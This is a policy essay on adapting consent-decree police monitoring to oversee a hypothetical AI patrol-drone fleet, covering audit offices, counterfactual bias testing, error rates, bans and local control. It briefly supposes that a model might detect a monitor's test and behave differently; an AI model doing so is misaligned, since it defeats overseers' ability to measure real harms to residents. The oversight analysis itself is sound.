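Someone has to watch for these events after the monitor leaves. The Office of the Consent Decree Monitor recommended that New Orleans rely on several institutions, including the police department's own audit unit, the city council and a civilian police monitor. It also urged the city to enforce an ordinance requiring an outside audit every two years. That may be enough for a police department, but the drone would have 200,000 encounters and 24 software updates between audits.

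Civilian bodies are often weak. Cleveland's police commission struggled for years to fill its seats. The city refused to give it records for more than two years, until the Justice Department went to court in 2021. The city later introduced a new promotions process without consulting the commission, although the city's charter required it to. The Cleveland Community Police Commission's *CPC Calls for Strong Local Accountability as Consent Decree Appeal Moves Forward* (2026) argues that the city needs an accountability system that can stand on its own. The commission has an interest in making this argument, but the history supports it.

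In Pittsburgh, the mayor's office went to court to keep documents about the G20 protests from the police review board, and the mayor replaced five of the board's seven members. A body that depends on the mayor for members or on the Justice Department for records may lose its independence just when residents need it.

The best choice for the patrol drone would be a small audit office under an elected city auditor, with its powers written into the city charter. It should have direct access to the drones' logs and video, a budget the mayor can't cut alone, and the right to go to court if the city or vendor refuses to cooperate. Its staff would take over the monthly reviews and the monitor's power to ground automated patrols for up to 72 hours. Residents should help choose what it investigates, because people who live under the flight paths will notice problems that nobody thought to log. Cleveland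 never wrote down how its oversight bodies should divide their work, so the charter should specify who handles complaints, who tests updates and who reports to the council.

The office should start work a year before supervision ends. The office and the monitor would review the same encounters without seeing each other's findings. If the monitor found 40 serious failures and the office found 38 of them, the monitor would be adding very little, and the judge could dismiss the monitor. If the office found only 20, the judge should extend supervision until the office improved, even if the drone had met every target.

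## Does the comparison between police and machines hold?

The case for supervising coercive AI in the way that courts supervise police departments depends on four claims:

1. Operators of coercive AI, like police departments, are unreliable reporters of their own failures.
2. Outside supervision has improved police conduct under identifiable conditions.
3. Cities and courts can recreate those conditions for AI.
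4. No alternative does better.

Few writers have directly compared consent decrees with AI oversight. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, comes closest, in a short passage on lawsuits that aim to reform whole agencies. Such suits could help courts identify harms that an algorithm does to many people at once, but Haim finds that the few so far have achieved little. Most led to superficial inquiries into how agencies bought their software, or to vendors and agencies dividing the blame.

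Work from 2025 and 2026 on governing AI mostly borrows from institutions other than police oversight. Stanford Law School (2026) compares four models for a body to govern AI in criminal justice, including a sentencing commission and a congressional committee, but none is a court-appointed monitor. Darmon and Reed (2026), in *Courts for AI Constitutions*, propose courts to interpret the written principles that AI companies give their models. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) is closer to the police comparison because it suggests that research on police accountability could help to govern automated policing.

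### Whether operators report their own failures

An operator can't report errors that it never looks for. *From Weapons to Events* (2026) cites two American police departments that routinely used software to analyse audio from officers' body cameras, although nobody had assessed the software's accuracy.

Operators also make claims that outsiders can't check. Chicago's police used an algorithm to list people likely to be involved in shootings, and kept the model secret. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the department said the list identified likely victims, but an outside study found that it correlated only with arrests for shootings. Haim reports that immigration officers at the Department of Homeland Security pressed for changes to a tool that assessed whether to detain people, until the department adjusted it to suit their preference for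 detention.

Vendors' records have similar problems. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites a 2022 Delaware court decision about ShotSpotter gunshot sensors. The court quoted a company analyst's testimony that staff change the classification of a sound "per the instruction of the customer". Police can have good reasons to request a change, such as finding shell casings, but a record that they can ask the vendor to change isn't independent evidence of what the system detected.

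Even when an error becomes public, the operator may not explain it. Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* describes how police arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 after facial recognition linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota. She spent more than five months in jail, despite having proof that she was in Tennessee when the fraud took place. The police admitted "a few errors", pointed to a partner agency's use of AI and did not apologise to her. Vagle calls AI used this way an "accountability sink", because officials can blame the machine and nobody has to answer for the arrest.

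Officials can also blame people to protect the machine. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a face match, the companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the investigators, as Green (2022) recounts in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. But the same chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. In New Orleans, a police captain flagged the live face-match alerts. Operators sometimes disclose failures, but a court can't count on that, so this claim holds.

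### When supervision of the police has worked

Court supervision has probably reduced police misconduct somewhat, though the evidence is thin. It seems to work best when an independent monitor can see the evidence, someone has the power to compel changes, and the department's leaders cooperate.

Christy Lopez led the Justice Department's investigation of the police in Ferguson, Missouri. In *The Trump administration gave up on federal oversight of police agencies* (Balko, 2019), she says that most decrees that failed to change policing significantly had no independent monitor enforcing them. Lopez has a stake in defending decrees, but her account fits Goh's finding that decrees without a monitor made no significant difference to killings.

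Access to evidence seems to matter in challenges to algorithms too. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) classifies challenges to policing technology by how much access the challengers got. Challengers with full access won new rules for facial recognition in Detroit and helped end predictive policing programmes in Los Angeles and in Pasco County, Florida. Eric Loomis got no access to the algorithm that had scored him before his sentencing in Wisconsin, and he lost. Access may not have caused all of these results, because an agency that expects to lose may open its files and settle.

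The clearest evidence that reform needs someone who can compel changes comes from Cleveland and Miami, where the Justice Department's unenforceable letters failed. Reform also seems to need cooperative leaders, most clearly in Pittsburgh, where police used more force after the reforming chief left. But these conditions were identified in hindsight from a few cities, and nobody has tested which matters most. In Albuquerque, police shootings reached a record despite a monitor and a judge. The claim about outside supervision is therefore plausible but less well supported than the claim about self-reporting.

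Lopez also warns against judging a decree too early by the number of reported uses of force, which should rise once officers start reporting properly. A city that begins to supervise its drones should likewise expect to find more errors in the first few months, and shouldn't punish the staff who find them.

### Where machines are easier to supervise

The patrol drone could log every encounter, and another program could review every log. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) points out that the alternative to automated review is often no review, a fair point about most police encounters.

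A system keeps useful logs only if someone designs it to. Georgetown Law's *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy* (2024) therefore recommends that regulators have the power to require designs that make compliance verifiable. The evidence on body cameras is also a reason not to expect too much from recordings. *From Weapons to Events* cites a trial in which force was about half as likely on shifts with cameras, but also a review that found inconsistent effects across studies.

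A monitor can rerun a drone's decision but not an officer's. This would help address the Justice Department's objection in Minneapolis and Louisville that unequal treatment of racial groups doesn't prove intentional discrimination. The monitor could take a recording of a man the drone followed, change only his skin colour, and run both versions through the same software. If the decision changed in many such pairs, the monitor would know that skin colour was affecting it. The alterations would have to look natural, and a model that detected the test might behave differently.

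Machines are also easier to correct, because the vendor can change the whole fleet with one update. A police chief who changes a rule has to retrain every officer, and some will carry on as before.

### Where machines are harder to supervise

The fleet's identical software also gives every drone the same faults. Suppose a department has 500 officers who each have 200 encounters a year, and ten of them make a mistake that wrongs someone in a tenth of their encounters. Those ten officers wrong 200 people a year. If drones handled the same number of encounters as the whole department and their software made the same mistake at the same rate, they would wrong about 27 people a day and pass the officers' annual total in just over a week.

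Whether the shared software is an advantage therefore depends on how quickly someone notices a fault. If reviewers judged ten random encounters a day, they would expect to find about seven wrongful ones in the first week of this fault, compared with fewer than one at the usual 1% error rate. If they saved the same checks for the end of the month, they would find the fault after it had affected more than 800 people. Monthly updates make quick checks more urgent, because each update may introduce a new fault as well as fix an old one.

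Software also has no job to lose and no conscience. O'Keefe (2026) argues in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that government employees limit abuses of power because they have their own values, a duty to obey the law and a reason to fear prosecution. Perfectly obedient AI systems could replace these employees. If a mayor told 500 officers to follow members of an opposition party, some would probably refuse or tell a reporter. The drone fleet could start following those members after one change to its settings.

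The monitor should therefore watch the people who instruct the drones as closely as the drones themselves. Two named officials should have to approve every change to what the fleet looks for, and the log should record who asked for the change and why. Because these officials can lose their jobs, the court has someone it can hold responsible.

Courts have supervised a technology vendor before. After the American antitrust case against Microsoft, they set up a Technical Committee to monitor the company's compliance with the 2002 judgments. Ron Schnell, a software engineer, ran the committee from 2005 to 2011 (American Antitrust Institute, *Making Big Tech Antitrust Remedies Stick Beyond the Courtroom*). A drone monitor would need similar expertise. Monitors are now common in settlements with companies, but CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance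 Reform* (2026) reports persistent doubts about whether monitors produce lasting change.

AI systems' decisions can be hard to explain. Vagle argues that police who use such a system can't investigate its errors properly, because neither they nor the public can see how it reached its answer. This is a serious problem for someone like Lipps, who needs to know why the police suspect her, but less so for a monitor, who can measure how often the drone is wrong without knowing why. Explanations can also mislead. Green cites studies in which they made people trust an algorithm's recommendations more, including wrong ones.

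A monitor could probably get better evidence about a drone fleet than about a police department, provided the city's contract with the vendor guarantees access. The power to compel changes is harder to recreate because it usually comes from a court case, which requires someone with legal grounds to sue.

### Waiting for harm

A federal police decree normally comes only after the Justice Department has found a pattern of unlawful policing, though the department seldom has to prove it in court. By then, residents have suffered the misconduct and waited through the investigation and negotiations.

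In New Orleans, 39 months passed between the start of the investigation and the monitor's appointment. At a 1% error rate, the patrol drone would have about 3,250 wrongful encounters in that time, not counting any before the investigation began.

This delay is hard to avoid with the police, because a city can't send all its officers home until they pass a test. But it can ground its automated patrols while pilots still fly to emergencies, so waiting for a pattern of harm before supervising the fleet is unacceptable.

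The distinction between an incident and a pattern also matters less for software. Investigators need more cases to learn whether other officers would follow the wrong person as one officer did. If a drone makes that mistake, the monitor can test its software on the same recording and similar ones, and may know within a day whether the whole fleet would repeat it.

A federal judge can't appoint a monitor for a city that nobody has sued. Supervision from the first flight would need a city ordinance or state law that creates the monitor, guarantees access to the evidence and lets residents go to state court if the city breaks the rules. The monitor would use the same methods as under a consent decree, but their legal basis would be new.

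### Justification and public approval

Green offers a way to act before harm occurs. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, 20 of which restrict "solely" automated decisions. He argues that such policies mostly don't work, because people are bad at spotting an algorithm's mistakes. In London, for example, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces this tendency to defer to machines but doesn't eliminate it.

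Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment of each decision. His evidence is therefore a reason not to rely on the patrol drone's pilot, but it has little bearing on a monitor who studies thousands of encounters afterwards. He also objects that people may accept an algorithm the government should never have adopted if they believe someone is overseeing it, and this objection does apply to monitors. For example, a city could point to its respected monitor whenever residents asked why it needed the drone at all.

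Green would first make the agency justify the algorithm in writing by explaining how much human discretion the decision needs and showing that the algorithm is trustworthy enough for the stakes. Timing a speeding car needs little discretion, so a well-tested camera might pass. Deciding whether a teenager beside a parked car looks like a thief needs a lot, so Green would leave that to people unless rigorous research showed that the software improved their decisions.

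The agency would also have to test any human safeguard before relying on it. For the patrol drone, pilots could watch simulated flights with known mistakes. If they stopped the drone on only a few of those flights, the city shouldn't count pilots as a safeguard.

The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It requires departments to report on a surveillance technology's proposed uses, impacts and governance, and the city council discusses the report at a public meeting and votes on it. *Infrastructuring Contestability* (2025) suggests that police should also publish their strategy in a standard, machine-readable form, so that a city can test competing systems against that strategy before buying one.

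The obvious weakness of council approval is that the vendor can replace the software a month after the vote. O'Keefe wants federal uses of AI that are especially open to abuse to require approval from Congress, and each approval would list the changes the agency may later make. Congress could also write the approval so that breaking a required safeguard cancels it. A city could copy both ideas, but someone would still have to check what the vendor had changed and whether the safeguards worked.

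A council's approval also can't stop officers from using other tools without its knowledge, as they did in New Orleans. Green would require agencies to keep monitoring how people use the algorithm after it is adopted. His proposal is a better way than a consent decree to decide whether a system should exist, but it still needs an outside monitor once the system is running.

### Prohibiting some uses

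Some uses of AI may be wrong however well the system works. Green argues that police facial recognition would be unjust even if it were accurate, and that cities should ban it. Monitors mainly look for broken rules and mistakes, so this kind of objection is largely outside their job.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises a related concern about "perfect enforcement", where AI systems detect and penalise even the most minor offences. It warns that this could obstruct legal reform and give whoever controls the systems unprecedented power. A drone that correctly reported every jaywalker might satisfy every rule in a decree, but residents could still reasonably object to living under that level of enforcement.

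The use of force is the clearest case for a ban. Reason (2020) argues for prohibiting machines from using force against people while allowing robots to defuse bombs. Supervision works by learning from errors, which is a poor method when an error can kill someone. If an armed drone used force on 100 people a year, a monitor would need three years of data, covering 300 people and no wrongful cases, to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%.

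A ban is also easier to check than a promise to use a system carefully, because the monitor mainly has to establish whether the function is on. But people can get around a ban by asking someone else to run the system, so a ban on weapons or on scanning every face in a crowd would still need inspections, though fewer. A ban is better than supervision for these uses, but it would be excessive for a drone that only flies to fires, which poses little risk to people's liberty.

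### Leaving it to elected officials

Sceptics of consent decrees would rather trust local voters. When the Justice Department abandoned the Louisville and Minneapolis decrees in 2025, Harmeet Dhillon, who headed its civil rights division, said such decrees hand control of policing to "unelected and unaccountable bureaucrats" (Six, *DOJ to Dismiss Reforms, Lawsuits Against Ky., Mpls. Police Agencies*). Walter Olson of the Cato Institute, quoted by Balko, adds that a decree stops voters from changing direction even when mayors and councils change.

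Decrees are also expensive. *Minneapolis Police consent decrees*, from the conservative think tank American Experiment, cites a 2023 report that the average federal police decree lasts nine and a half years. Police Magazine's *AG Garland Announces New Rules Regulating Consent Decree Monitors* (2021) puts the typical cost of a monitoring team at $1 million to $2 million a year. At that rate, the monitor alone would cost roughly $10 million to $19 million over an average decree.

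Local control is a stronger alternative to court supervision for machines than for the police, because a city can cancel a software contract but can't do without a police force. In February 2024 Chicago announced, without an order from a federal judge, that it would stop using ShotSpotter that September. That seven-month schedule was much shorter than any consent decree.

But elected officials have to know about a problem and want to fix it. Stanford Law School's *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026) notes that judges could exclude unreliable evidence, prosecutors could decline to use untrustworthy tools and police could vet their vendors carefully, but finds that this isn't happening. Voters may also be content with a system that mostly harms other people. If the drones patrol three poor neighbourhoods, residents elsewhere benefit from any reduction in crime, and the drones seldom follow them.

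Balko replies to Olson that constitutional rights shouldn't depend on a popular vote. Lopez said that courts use decrees to protect people without political power, in places where local officials have repeatedly failed them. *Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. It argues that judicial review should guard against control by the majority and that AI systems need oversight separate from the systems.

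The sceptics are right that elected officials should decide whether to buy the drones, and should be free to get rid of them at any time, without involving a judge. But while the council keeps using the drones, it shouldn't be able to dismiss the monitor or cut off access to the logs on its own, because the people the drones follow may be too few to outvote everyone else.
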